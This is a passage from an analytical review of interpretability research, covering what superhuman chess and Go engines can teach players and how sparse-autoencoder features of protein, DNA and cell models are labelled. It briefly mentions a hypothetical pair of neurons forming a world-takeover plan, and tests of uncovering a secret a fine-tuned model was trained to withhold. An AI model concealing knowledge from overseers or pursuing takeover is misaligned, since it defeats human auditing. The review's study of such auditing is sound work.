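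jk_182 questions whether the concept is new. Grandmasters already know that a bishop move can provoke a weakness. They may have missed 9.Bg5 because they didn't see the queen sacrifice four moves later, in which case they lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate and not its concepts. This would not explain why the scores rose, since nobody's calculation improves much in an hour, but it does weaken the claim that the first-phase failures reveal knowledge unique to machines. Schut and colleagues partly agree. They describe the concept as a new combination of known elements, and suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in which ideas they treat as relevant in a given position.

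That account is plausible, and it would make the new knowledge less like a new concept and more like a better sense of when to use the old ones. Such a sense is hard to test without knowing how far it extends. The study used only standard chess positions, as Lomasov and colleagues note, so it doesn't show whether the concepts hold in unfamiliar set-ups. Others could at least check a written description against new positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores explanations of chess moves this way, by how well the motifs they describe generalise to new positions.

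## Putting game engines' ideas into words and lessons

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts saw positions, moves and variations, not concept vectors. Any strong engine can produce such material, and the researchers used the activations only to choose which positions to show. Players have learned from engines' moves for years without anyone looking inside a network, so for them interpretability is worth the effort only if it teaches something they would miss by studying those moves.

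### Learning from what engines play

Go has the best records of how a superhuman program changed human play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, rated every move:

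decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own choice a 54% chance of winning and the professional's choice 51%, the professional's move has a quality of 97. The team then estimated how quality changed each year, adjusting for which players were active. Quality stayed fairly flat from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

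To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played. If that was move 10, the game's novelty score was 60 − 10 = 50. The score tends to fall over the decades because the number of known sequences keeps growing. After 2016 it jumped, which means professionals were playing new sequences earlier in the game.

The table shows estimates from a regression relating the two measures. Each estimate is the difference in decision quality, in percentage points, from a familiar move played before superhuman AI, holding the player and move number fixed.

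| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar move | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Each player makes 30 of a game's first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who has not improved.

The role of novelty is less clear than the study's title suggests. Novel moves improved more than familiar ones but remained slightly worse. Each game has only one novel move, so these moves make up about 2% of the data and directly account for about 3% of the overall gain. A novel move could still help indirectly by leading to positions that the player understands better than the opponent. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

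They put more work into ruling out memorisation. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line also improved, and a memorised sequence would not help there. Finally, the jump in novelty hardly changed when the team added 600,000 moves from AI games to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copied AI openings would no longer count as novel.

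Together, these tests make pure memorisation unlikely. They don't show that players acquired new concepts, because players can also improve by dropping bad habits or by copying the style of a move without understanding the reasons for it. Players certainly do copy moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human moves and those of an algorithm like AlphaGo Zero has increased steeply since such an algorithm became publicly available in 2017.

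Comparing years also can't show that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players' decisions, cites an earlier natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new open-source program, did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. The comparison isn't perfect, because military service may also leave less time for practice, but it makes a general rise in standards a less likely explanation.

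*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of Go records, suggests that players benefit from observing the AI's reasoning. For a Go program, that reasoning is presumably the continuations and win rates it displays during analysis. The search produces these, and a player can read them without knowing anything about the network's activations.

Players also study whole patterns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, about joseki, the standard sequences for playing in a corner. During 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the joseki that people use, then dropped some in favour of its own. Silver says Go players now study these new sequences and that they have become normal in top competitions.

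Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan drew general patterns from AlphaZero's chess games in their 2019 book *Game Changer*. One, which Press and Golubev summarise, is the march of the rook's pawn. When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn all the way to h6, where it restricts the king's movement. This idea is nearly legible, since a club player can recognise it, say roughly when it applies and try it in the next game. Attacks with the h-pawn are much older than AlphaZero, so the new part is probably how often and in which positions the push is worthwhile.

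Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, observe that such discoveries had so far come from people analysing the programs' games, by hand or with an engine's help. This method depends on an expert noticing a pattern, so it will favour striking moves over quiet ones. It also reveals little about what the network computes. Sadler and Regan's pattern describes how AlphaZero plays, and AlphaZero could play that way without representing anything like "march of the rook's pawn".

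### Matching players' words to activations

Go players have a rich vocabulary for describing the board, and much of it is hard to define. A short program can detect an atari, which is a threat to capture stones on the next move, but nobody has a reliable program for detecting sente, which roughly means having the initiative. This is a problem for the AlphaZero probes, which needed a written function for every concept.

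Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, got around this problem by using reviewers' comments as labels. They collected 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games move by move. Each label recorded whether the comment on a position contained a given word. They chose 30 Go terms and, as a control, 60 other words, such as "the" and "hope". They then fitted linear probes to every layer of two networks. One had learned to imitate human games and played at a good amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, was trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero.

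Their score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Go term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
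| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. But their average scores were only 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for four patterns that the team could detect with rules, such as walls and eyes. Much of this gap comes from the labels, because reviewers often don't mention an atari that everyone can see and sometimes mention things that never happened on the board. A score of 0.66 for sente is therefore weak evidence of how well the network represents initiative.

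The probes for rule-based patterns worked best in early layers, while those for Go terms worked best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks form high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments. That is plausible, but a comment also depends on what the reviewer found worth discussing, and later layers may just be better at indicating where the important events are. The control word "opponents" shows how weak the link between comments and abstractions can be. It scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly every Go term, presumably because reviewers use it in certain kinds of position.

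The scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, although one was an amateur-level imitator and the other, ELF OpenGo, was far stronger. So the terms that the probes could detect barely distinguish the two networks, and ELF OpenGo's advantage probably comes mostly from something else. Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that either network uses the concepts. Their method extends the search to concepts that people can name but not program, but by design it is limited to the reviewers' vocabulary.

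Language models can now write the commentary themselves, but a fluent explanation of a strong move may have nothing to do with why the move is strong. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cites earlier work on language models for Go in which good moves came with inaccurate explanations and misused terms.

### Testing explanations as small programs

One way to check an explanation is to turn it into a program and run it on new positions, but a readable program can still give bad advice. Krishnan and Martens wrote seven patterns, including forks and pins, as logical rules that suggest moves. On 325,830 positions, Stockfish 14 rated every rule's suggestions worse than random legal moves. A rule that finds a possible fork doesn't check whether the fork loses a piece.

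Press and Golubev ask for something easier, a property that explains why one move is better than another. They call such a property a motif and write it as a short Python function that returns True or False for a position. They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave a modest advantage and a weaker move lost it. From each, Stockfish 18 produced three groups of later positions:

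- Positives come after the best move and keep the advantage.
- Negatives come after the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives come after the best move too, but the player has since made a mistake and lost the advantage.

Press and Golubev give a language model four positives and four negatives, and it proposes motifs. They then test each motif on eight new positions from each of three groups (positives, negatives and nearby negatives) and use the lowest of the three accuracies as its score. A motif that is right for seven of the positives, six of the negatives and two of the nearby negatives scores 2/8, or 0.25. The nearby negatives help catch accidental differences. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the original examples perfectly, but the pawn will usually still be there after White has lost the advantage through a mistake.

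When asked directly, language models mostly produced motifs like that one. A motif from Anthropic's Opus 5 only checked that each side had a queen and at least one rook, and it scored zero.

BinProp, an alternative by Press and Golubev, first builds a library of motifs. A language model proposes 100 functions, one at a time, and BinProp runs each on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap exceeds one percentage point, unless the motif largely duplicates a better one. To explain a move, it picks motifs that have large gaps and fit the examples, and a language model puts them into words. The same procedure works for Go, with KataGo evaluating the positions.

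| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |

BinProp improved the score for all eight models tested, in both games. In chess, the average rose from 0.079 to 0.235.

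These scores are still low, and a typical BinProp explanation gets most of at least one group wrong. A function that answered True or False by tossing a coin for each position would average about 0.35, because even its worst group would usually contain two to four correct answers out of eight. Real motifs score lower because they tend to give the same answer for many similar boards, so a motif that fails on one group often gets nearly all of it wrong. The coin-tossing function is still not a better explanation, and BinProp would reject it for having no gap.

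Higher-scoring motifs seem to contain more chess knowledge. Press and Golubev combined sets of ten motifs into simple evaluators, and the sets with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better (correlation 0.66). The evidence from human preferences is less conclusive. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%). On questions where the players were unanimous, the share was 74.6%, but the interval was even wider and also included 50%. Nobody tested whether the explanations made anyone play better.

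BinProp uses no activations. Press and Golubev compared it with Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, which runs 21 concept probes on Leela Chess Zero's activations and gives the top five concepts to a language model. With Fable 5 as the language model, this method scored 0.051, hardly better than asking Fable 5 directly and far below BinProp's 0.296. This is the most direct comparison available between a method that looks inside the engine and one that doesn't. But the commentary method was built to produce prose, and any commentary that Fable 5 couldn't faithfully turn into code scored zero. Its 21 concepts were also already known. The result is evidence against giving known concepts from probes to a commentator, but it is little evidence about methods that look for unknown ones.

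Most of BinProp's 192 chess motifs are familiar too, such as extra material, the bishop pair and dangerous passed pawns, but some are odd. One counts material only on the squares from c3 to f6. Another, from Opus 5, checks whether the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A chess book is unlikely to put it that way, though a strong player would recognise the idea of running out of safe moves. Fable 5's motifs are often hard to learn from because 19 of its 20 combine several ideas, so the same motif can be true for different reasons in different positions. Opus 5 scored almost as well with mostly single ideas, so the complexity isn't necessary.

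### The case for new words

All these methods describe engines in terms that people or language models already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing terms can't be enough. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world up differently, and that even concepts the two seem to share would differ on closer inspection. Stockfish offers some support for this, since its network and its hand-written rules use different criteria for king safety.

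They then treat understanding a machine as a problem of communication. People need to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own with the right amount of detail. A complete list of a network's calculations is exact but useless to a reader, while a remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is easy to grasp but too vague to predict a move. Words that stay in use fall between these extremes, because people rarely need a very specific word and learn little from a very general one.

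Their last premise is that familiar names can bias how people understand machine concepts. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to exactly what they mean by sentiment. A new name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them to check. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that people should coin new words for machine concepts, and could then combine these with ordinary words, as in "houseboat".

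Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they say long descriptions are cumbersome. This reduces the claim in their title to one about convenience, and a short name only saves time once somebody has the idea. Nobody has produced a description from which a player could learn when to use the AlphaZero concept behind the bishop's detour to g5, and a name wouldn't supply one. Hewitt and colleagues partly recognise this problem, saying that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it and that a useful new word has to be within the learner's reach.

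Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general concept behind AlphaGo's move 37, and Schut and colleagues assume the same. But in the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver describes the move in ordinary Go terms. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, whereas players learn to make one only on the third or fourth. He says that players now find this reasonable and that it is part of Go knowledge. So existing words were enough to describe the move and let players try the idea. Silver's account doesn't settle whether players also know when a shoulder hit on the fifth line is good.

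The experiments use language models, which turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word with its own embedding and adjusted only those numbers until the model responded to the word as intended. One new word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could see which answers the word produced.

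In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended this to concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They also asked the model what its new words meant. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model's definition began "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such definitions, the team replaced the new word in a prompt with its definition and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

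Some definitions passed this test because they contained what the team calls machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. This supports the premise that people and models use words differently. It also shows that a definition can work on the model and still mean nothing to a person. Length, flattery and wrong answers are all ideas that people already had, so these experiments mostly show people teaching words to models.

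The technique doesn't carry over directly to AlphaZero, which takes a board as input and has no vocabulary to extend. In chess, the nearest equivalent to a new word would be a label for a set of example positions. Schut and colleagues already had such sets, but readers of their two published puzzles struggled to see what the positions had in common.

### Foxes, cars and pointed shapes

Sometimes a concept looks alien only because nobody has found the right ordinary word for it. One neuron in an image classifier is a standard example of a neuron with no single meaning, because it responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. In an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued that the neuron detects pointed objects. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

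Cammarata makes the same argument about language models. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The increase may reflect different standards as well as better tools, and neurons with one main meaning may also have others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, which provides some independent support for studying neurons.

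If Cammarata is right, some of the apparent need for new words comes from poor labelling. Similarly, Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed complicated until someone labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But "pointed" may not be quite the right word either. Many people would call a Dobermann's muzzle pointed, so someone who knew only the label might predict the wrong response. Hewitt and colleagues expect familiar names to cause this kind of error.

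Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks people may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but that it will be hard to guarantee their understanding is complete. His deliberately absurd example is a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Both labels would be correct, but no one would expect what the neurons do together. This matters more to a safety auditor, who needs to know that nothing important is missing, than to a chess player, who can benefit from one correct idea without understanding the rest of the network.

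The evidence from chess so far favours learned features over neurons, since the players who rated parts of Leela's network for Lin and colleagues found the features much more consistent. Cammarata's approach might raise the neurons' rating, because people can miss what a few boards have in common just as easily as what foxes and cars have in common.

### Looking up similar activations

Researchers usually interpret neurons and SAE features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, so most of the interpretation may come from those inputs. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested this idea on Gemma 2, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. The study stored 26 million of the model's activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored ones and proposes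 a common theme in their texts. The method then averages the matching activations into a direction, subtracts that direction from the new activation and searches again for the next theme.

They compared this with an SAE trained on roughly a billion activations and with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Two of the tests required discovering something that a fine-tuned model had learned not to say, either a secret word or its user's assumed gender.

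| Task | Retrieval | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Telling it apart from closely related text (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Guessing the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Retrieval did better on everything except the secret word, although the study's abstract reports that it did better on secrets too. It also found more of the main themes in passages from Wikipedia and summaries of US bills. It first failed on the bills because the stored documents contained too little legal text, and adding more fixed this without retraining. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained methods do not yet extract insights beyond what one can retrieve from their training data.

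The conclusion is fair for these tasks, but people knew the answer to every task in advance, so a method would have received no credit for finding a real but unfamiliar concept. Retrieval also relies on averages, subtractions and other linear operations, so it can't find a concept that the model stores nonlinearly or computes over several layers.

For game models, the result is only a reason for suspicion. It concerns one language model, and retrieval works there partly because the stored texts are mostly self-explanatory. A language model can read ten passages about music and identify the theme, but ten chess positions with similar activations have no such obvious theme, and finding one may be the hardest part. Even if the result did hold for chess, there could still be new ideas to find. Text written by people mostly contains ideas that people have, but AlphaZero's games against itself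 could contain ideas that no player has had, and looking up similar positions might be a good way to find them.

This suggests a simple baseline for the AlphaZero study. Researchers could take a position where AlphaZero's plan is surprising, collect the positions with the most similar activations, and teach a weaker version of AlphaZero from those instead of from the prototypes of a fitted concept vector. If the weaker version improved just as much, the concept vector would be unnecessary for teaching it.

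## Protein, genome and cell models, and the features nobody can name

A chess player can look at ten positions with similar activations and try to see what they have in common, but this is much harder with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 standard types. Even an expert can't tell much from reading ten of these strings, so researchers compare a protein model's features with databases of what biologists know about each protein. This makes known biology easy to recognise, but thousands of features match nothing in the databases, and any new biology would have to be among them.

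### Filling in hidden amino acids

A protein language model learns from sequences alone. ESM-2, the model in most of these studies, receives sequences with about 15% of the amino acids hidden and has to predict them from the rest, as *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains. For each hidden amino acid, training reduces the quantity

−ln p(correct amino acid)

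A model that guesses evenly among the 20 types gives the correct type a probability of 0.05 and scores 3.0. One that gives it a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

The training data don't include a protein's shape, function or family, but information about these helps a model guess missing amino acids. Suppose the amino acids at positions 20 and 75 touch when the chain folds, and hold together because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one charge may break the protein unless the other reverses too. Over evolution, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A model that learns this can use one to predict the other, and in doing so encodes something about the protein's shape. According to *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*, the ESM-2 models that are better at filling in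 amino acids also yield better predictions of structure. A review, *From conservation scores to language models*, cites an analysis of protein models in which up to 63% of the high-confidence attention weights connected amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance.

Some evidence suggests that these models mostly store such evolutionary patterns and learn little of the physics of folding. If so, many of their features should be familiar to biologists, who also group proteins by comparing sequences and noting which positions stay the same.

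### Matching features to a database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and 8 million weights. At each layer, every amino acid in a protein has an activation of 320 numbers. They collected these activations for 5 million proteins and trained SAEs with 10,240 features per layer, 32 times the length of each activation.

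They then ran the SAEs on 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database that human curators review, and compared each feature with 433 annotated concepts. These include binding sites, motifs (short recurring patterns) and domains (longer stretches that usually fold as a unit). A feature counts as active on an amino acid if its strength exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of those amino acids that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated amino acids that the feature finds. The score combines them:

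F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature, f/7653, is active on two amino acids in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set. These domains belong to enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All 90 activations fall inside the domains, so precision is 1. But recall is only 0.011, because the domains contain roughly 8,200 amino acids in total. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.011 / 1.011, or about 0.02, even though the feature detects every domain with no false positives. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall per domain, which raises both recall and F1 to 1.

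This correction is sensible but generous. A feature counts as matched if its F1 exceeds 0.5, and a feature with a recall of 1 reaches 0.5 with a precision of only one third. Such a feature could be active outside the concept nearly twice as often as inside it. But a match has to pass in two separate halves of the data, which is an important safeguard because each layer has more than 4 million feature-concept pairs, and some would pass once by luck.

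The table compares SAE features with single neurons. The counts of matches come from the best layer for each.

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches | 46 | 2,548 |
| Matches as a share of the number per layer | 14% | 25% |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 |

Simon and Zou emphasise the increase from 46 matching neurons to 2,548 matching SAE features, and take it as strong evidence that ESM-2 packs several concepts into each neuron. But the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the share of features that match a concept is less than twice the share of neurons that do. The number of different concepts matched is better evidence. Neurons matched about 3% of the 433 concepts and SAE features matched 33%, though a larger dictionary has more chances to match a concept.

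The 25% figure probably overstates the share of features that matched a concept. Elsewhere, Simon and Zou state that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of the features. In their methods section, they describe counting feature-concept pairs, which could explain the difference because a feature that matches two concepts would count twice. Either way, at least three quarters of the features had no match.

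Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues at MIT published a similar study in *PNAS* in 2025. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes an SAE that spreads the activity of about 480 neurons over about 20,000 nodes. The team asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compare the nodes with known properties of each protein, such as its family, function and location in the cell. The nodes most often encoded protein families and certain functions, including several metabolic processes. Like Simon and Zou, the team found single neurons hard to interpret. Gujral expects new biology to come later, "when the models get a lot more powerful".

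### A Nudix box with no entry

Some apparent errors are gaps in the database. Feature f/939 in InterPLM is active on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that helps certain enzymes bind metal ions. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, except one, B2GFH1. This activation counts as a false alarm in the F1 calculation.

Simon and Zou looked at the part of B2GFH1 around the activation and found that it closely resembled the annotated motifs. They then checked InterPro, another protein database, whose entry for this protein mentions a Nudix motif. So the feature was very probably right and Swiss-Prot was incomplete.

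This check is limited because an InterPro match shows that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, but not that it occurs at the position the feature identified. InterPro also assigns most motifs by comparing sequences with known patterns, so its agreement with a sequence model does not provide the independent evidence that a laboratory measurement would. The Nudix box is also well known, so the feature belongs to what Schut and colleagues call M∩H, the knowledge that people and the model share, even though one database lacked this instance.

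Another InterPLM feature, f/9046, is active in bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars, next to the places where one annotated protein binds its sugar compound and a magnesium ion. Simon and Zou use this to suggest specific, unmeasured positions where similar proteins without annotations bind the same things, and they accept that these predictions need further validation. Their examples are also selected cases, so anyone who wanted to fill database gaps this way would need to know how many apparent false alarms are missing entries and how many are errors.

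Many short protein motifs probably remain to be found. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs in plants, animals and fungi contained only about 350 in 2025, because identifying a motif by experiment takes so much work.

### When every feature gets a label

Simon and Zou also had Claude describe 1,200 features, including ones without a Swiss-Prot match. Claude wrote each description after seeing proteins that activated the feature to different degrees, along with their database records. It then used the description and the records of other proteins to predict how strongly those proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

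This is a real test because a vague description should fail it. But Claude only had to predict the feature's highest value in each protein, not which amino acids produced it. Suppose a feature responds to one loop found in most kinases, a large family of enzymes. The description "kinases" would score well even though it misses what the feature detects. Press and Golubev's method of testing chess explanations on nearby negatives would help here, since Claude could be asked to tell kinases that activate the feature from kinases that don't.

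Later projects have labelled far more features. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents 16,384 features from ESMC, a newer model in the ESM family. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), a group of GPT-5 agents described all of them and sorted them into 14 categories. These include 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic functions. If each feature has one category, the 11 largest categories cover all but 271 features, under 2% of the total.

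*RumiFold* (2026), which examines a language model trained to fold proteins, used a stricter rule and labelled only 13.7% of the features in its main SAE. It compared features against more concepts than InterPLM did, with 562 for single amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain from a few amino acids, much like f/7653.

The gap between 13.7% and 100% mostly reflects what counts as a label, though the models also differ. Biohub says its procedure "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". A procedure that always returns such a description will make an unfamiliar feature look familiar. James Fraser, a biophysicist not involved in the MIT study, made a related complaint about it in Lius's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. "We've got AI interpreting AI," he said, and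 he thought it very hard to tell directly what the features reveal.

### The prophage feature in Evo 2

Even a well-chosen label can fit some inputs better than others. Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, and its developers trained an SAE on it. They associated one feature, f/19746, with prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes.

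The feature was active almost exclusively in the prophages in some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy signal throughout or was active in places unrelated to prophages. The benchmark grouped the activations into regions and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for random guessing. The feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier built on Evo 2.

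If 100 of 1,000 stretches of DNA were prophages, a detector that found 65 of them and wrongly flagged 29 other stretches would have an MCC of about 0.64.

That is a good result for one feature, because a classifier can combine many parts of an activation and learn the task from examples. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but the uneven results suggest that it may respond to something that often accompanies them, such as a particular kind of viral gene, and that "prophage" is only an approximate name. Some of the false alarms might also be real prophages that nobody has annotated, as with the Nudix box. The average score can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers would have to examine the false alarms one by one.

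### An immunologist judges concepts and neurons

Database matching doesn't show whether a person could recognise more than the databases record. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) tested this with an expert in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. The two models they studied take a list of how active each gene is in a single cell. scGPT is a transformer that represents each cell with 512 numbers, and scVI is a smaller network that uses 50. The team trained SAEs on immune cells and used 5,000 concepts for scGPT and 500 for scVI.

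A list of cells that activate a concept doesn't show what they have in common, so the team tested which genes matter. They took a cell with a strong activation, found the most similar cell with none, and replaced the first cell's gene values with the second cell's, one gene at a time. If the concept's strength starts at 0.9 and replacing gene A lowers it to 0.3, gene A scores 0.6. If replacing gene B lowers it only to 0.88, gene B scores 0.02, which is too little to count. The team averaged these scores over ten cells, with three similar cells for each. Unlike a simple comparison of gene activity, this method shows which genes change the concept's strength, although the mixed cells it creates may not resemble any real cell.

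For each model, an immunologist then judged 20 random concepts and 20 random neurons without knowing which were which. The concepts were easier to interpret in both models. The labels included "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a type of immune cell that kills other cells, and "Chemotaxis. Secretion of chemokines", a process that guides cells to where they are needed.

For nearly half of the concepts, neither the expert nor an automatic comparison with known biological processes found an interpretation. The exact share is very uncertain because the samples are so small. If 10 of 20 random concepts have no interpretation, the true share could be between about 27% and 73%. With only one expert, we also don't know how far another would agree. Some of the labels are loose too. For example, the expert decided that one concept probably represents plasmacytoid dendritic cells, although some of its genes did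 not fit.

The automatic comparison has a clearer weakness. It searches for biological processes whose genes have high scores, but the standard list of processes omits 270 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT takes as input and 5,113 of the 8,000 (64%) that scVI does. Claye and colleagues call this the "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

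The study tested whether the expert could name a concept, not whether naming it taught the expert anything. The concepts also did not improve predictions, since a simple classifier identified cell types with 86% accuracy using the concepts and 87% using the neurons. The SAE preserved the information about cell types in a more readable form, as it should, but there is no sign yet of new knowledge that an immunologist could apply to other cells.

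### What an unnamed feature might be

An unmatched feature could reflect new biology, a gap in the database or an artefact. The protein studies suggest it could also be a fragment or variant of something biologists already know well, and this may be common.

Simon and Zou found three kinase features that respond to slightly different parts of the same binding site. They also found a cluster of features without Swiss-Prot labels that all seem to detect glycosyltransferases, the enzymes that transfer sugars. A biologist might have no name for any one of these features, but would know the enzymes involved.

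*Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how a protein model represents the alpha helix, a common spiral shape in proteins. Within a helix, the model's activations follow a pattern that repeats every seven amino acids. The post suggests that this repeating pattern, rather than any single direction, defines the helix. An SAE might then produce a separate feature for each part of the cycle. Each feature would look like nonsense on its own because it would respond only to every seventh amino acid, but together the features would represent the helix.

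Better matching can remove some of these cases. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, compare features with more than 20 sources of annotations. They also check whether the regions that activate a feature have the same local shape. The geometric study of ESM-2 also tests whether features correspond to local shapes. These checks work even if no curator has written about the protein. A feature that picks out the same shape in unrelated proteins is unlikely to be noise, even if it has no name. But a shared shape doesn't show that the feature is new to people, because somebody may have described that shape in a paper that no database covers.

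Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, suggest using SAE features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. This seems the right way to treat an unmatched feature. A biologist can use it to decide where to look, but still has to do most of the work of finding out what is there.

### Readable features from scrambled networks

SAEs can find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's sets of weights and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, but hundreds responded to one type of amino acid. The scrambled network still receives the sequence, so its activations differ between amino acids such as glycine and leucine, and an SAE can detect the difference.

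The shuffled-weights control is good evidence that the matched features depend on what ESM-2 learned, and it shows that the generous rule for recall doesn't create matches by itself. *RumiFold* reports a control for the SAE's training instead of the model's. Only 1.1% of the features in an untrained dictionary received a label, compared with 13.7% after training.

Neither control covers the unmatched features. Simon and Zou could count the binding-site features in the scrambled network because they knew what a binding site looks like in the data. To test an unmatched feature, one would check whether any feature of the scrambled network is active on the same amino acids. If one is, the unmatched feature probably reflects the sequences rather than anything the model learned. Running this test on all 10,240 features in a layer would take little compute.

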